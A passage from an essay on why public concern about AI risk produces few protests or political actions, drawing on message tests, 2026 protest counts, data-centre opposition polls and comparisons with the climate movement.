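| Mental health | Low, mostly because of one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

The existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk.

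The method, *maximum difference scaling*, is good at ranking messages because it stops people from calling everything important. But it can't show how many people a message would persuade. If the best message would persuade 30 people in a hundred to sign a petition and the worst would persuade 28, the worst could still rank last every time. The researchers also didn't count actual signatures.

The test also can't show that the extinction messages did badly because people felt unable to prevent extinction, since it didn't measure whether respondents thought a petition about extinction or one about jobs would work. The researchers offer three other explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Each is plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them. People may also have found the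 extinction messages hard to believe.

In the test, messages about AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction from superintelligence, even though people can do no more at home about the weapons. The lack of a household action therefore can't fully explain extinction's low score. The researchers suspect that the world's security problems raised the scores for weapons. People can also picture the effects of a bomb or an epidemic more easily than those of superintelligence.

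The findings about jobs are harder to reconcile with the resignation hypothesis. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but seldom connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. People can retrain on their own, and doing so seems to have replaced political action here, as the politics hypothesis would predict. But when the researchers asked about political action, jobs did best of all the themes. Perhaps people don't think of politics until someone suggests it, in which case campaigners could achieve a lot just by asking.

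### Letters, marches and data centres

ControlAI's count of 195,000 messages to lawmakers is the best evidence that AI risk, rather than other worries about AI, leads people to act, since the group campaigns specifically against superintelligence. Even if each message came from a different American adult, fewer than one adult in a thousand would have written, and many people write to two senators and a representative at once. But the count covers only messages sent through one group's tools, so the total number of people who have written to a politician about AI must be higher.

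Protests are easier to compare over time. The figures below come from *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer (a news site about AI), and from three news reports: Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*; Anadolu, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*; and Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported size | Main demand |
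|---|---|---|---|
| March | San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | An end to the AI race |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | An end to the AI race |
| 21 November | London | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 | A pause on advanced AI |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds | Regulation, and a halt to data centre expansion |

In October, protesters across the United States also called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to act, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

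The November march was probably the largest of these, and possibly three times the size of PauseAI's earlier record of 300. It was mainly about AI risk. One marcher told Anadolu that he was there because of "existential risk", which he knew sounded like science fiction. The turnout counts against a prediction that spring by Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who told Transformer that talk of extinction was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people" to a protest.

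The December march addressed both AI and environmental concerns, and its organisers included Extinction Rebellion, a group known for disruptive climate protests. Climate activists can take many actions at home, and many presumably take some. They still marched, so such actions evidently don't keep committed people away from politics.

These crowds are still tiny by the standards of the climate movement. Organisers counted more than 300,000 people at the People's Climate March in New York in 2014, about 300 times the highest estimate for the London march. In a 2021 Pew survey, roughly a third of the youngest American adults and a fifth of the oldest said they had donated, volunteered, contacted an official or attended a rally about climate change in the past year.

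No equivalent survey about AI seems to exist. ControlAI's count isn't comparable with Pew's figures because it covers one type of action through one organisation, while Pew asked people to recall four types through any organisation. The rates in the megastudy's control group aren't comparable either. Forty-one per cent of that group wrote to a representative, but they were taking part in a paid survey that gave them the letter to write.

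Far more people object to data centres than attend protests about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to building new data centres locally rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and summer of 2026. This increase was too large to be chance, unlike the increase in support for regulation. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres also became a prominent issue in major midterm races, which suggests that candidates thought voters cared.

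Residents object to data centres mostly because of electricity bills, water use and noise, not because they fear a catastrophe. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, but catastrophe was not one of them. Respondents most often expected harm to privacy (69 per cent), children's safety online (61 per cent) and jobs (58 per cent).

Searches show a similar pattern. Well-known researchers and executives warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anyone searched for "AI extinction" in the following two years. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

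In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued several leading developers to block further development of the most advanced AI, according to Claims Journal. The plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, so the lawsuit is at least partly about AI risk. It could have large effects if it succeeds, but nonprofits can bring a lawsuit with a few lawyers, so it is weak evidence of how many people are ready to act.

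Fear of AI has also led to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer suggests that such an attack was foreseeable, because people concerned about AI safety had alarmed the public before giving it a way to act. That may be right, but a single case is poor evidence. Within two days, police had also arrested two people for shooting at the same house, reportedly with no connection to the first man.

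### Other reasons for small crowds

Few people join AI protests compared with the number who say they are worried. The resignation hypothesis can explain this, but so can several other things. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that its protests are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, turnout is low because of whom the movement has recruited.

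In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, says that climate groups use very different methods but agree on the goal of slowing and reversing warming. By contrast, she sees no shared aim among screenwriters who strike over AI, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence. Rogers also thinks that climate change and AI are both "too terrifying to contemplate", which is close to the resignation hypothesis. But terror alone can't explain why people stay at home, because climate marches have been large.

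John Sherman, who runs a campaign group called the AI Risk Network, thinks the main obstacle is that people feel powerless. He told Transformer that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference". The megastudy supports this view for climate change, but nobody appears to have run the same experiment for AI.

A lack of household actions doesn't necessarily prevent a mass movement, either. In June 1982, perhaps a million people rallied in New York against nuclear weapons. A household could do nothing about those weapons except dig a shelter. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the strength of the anti-nuclear movement by people's memories. Millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and pictures of Hiroshima were widely known. AI has not yet caused a disaster close to that scale. We also can't conclude from the nuclear case that people marched because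 they had nothing to do at home, since they had many other reasons to be afraid.

Comparing different worries about AI doesn't settle the matter either. People can take personal action on several of the more popular ones. Parents can keep a child off a chatbot, and workers can learn a new trade. In the message test, concerns about jobs and children produced more political action than concern about extinction, the reverse of what one might expect if having no personal action to take pushed people into politics. But jobs and children are also more familiar and closer to people's lives, and any of these differences could explain the result.

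The same problem affects every comparison between AI and climate change. The climate movement offers more household actions, but it is also decades older and much richer, and people can see floods and heatwaves on the news. Nobody can control for all those differences to isolate the effect of household actions.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart with an experiment. They would show worried people the same description of AI risk, then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would read about a household action, such as cancelling a subscription, with an honest estimate of its effect. Another would read about occasions when letters to lawmakers had worked. The third would get both, and the fourth neither. The researchers would then count how many people in each group wrote to a lawmaker that week, and how many wrote again a month later.

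If people are resigned because they have nothing to do at home, those who learned about the household action would write more letters. If the lack of a household action pushes people into politics, those who learned about one would write fewer. The climate experiments on spillover suggest that the difference would be small either way. If reading about successful letters made a much larger difference, then worried people lack confidence in politics, which a household action wouldn't give them.
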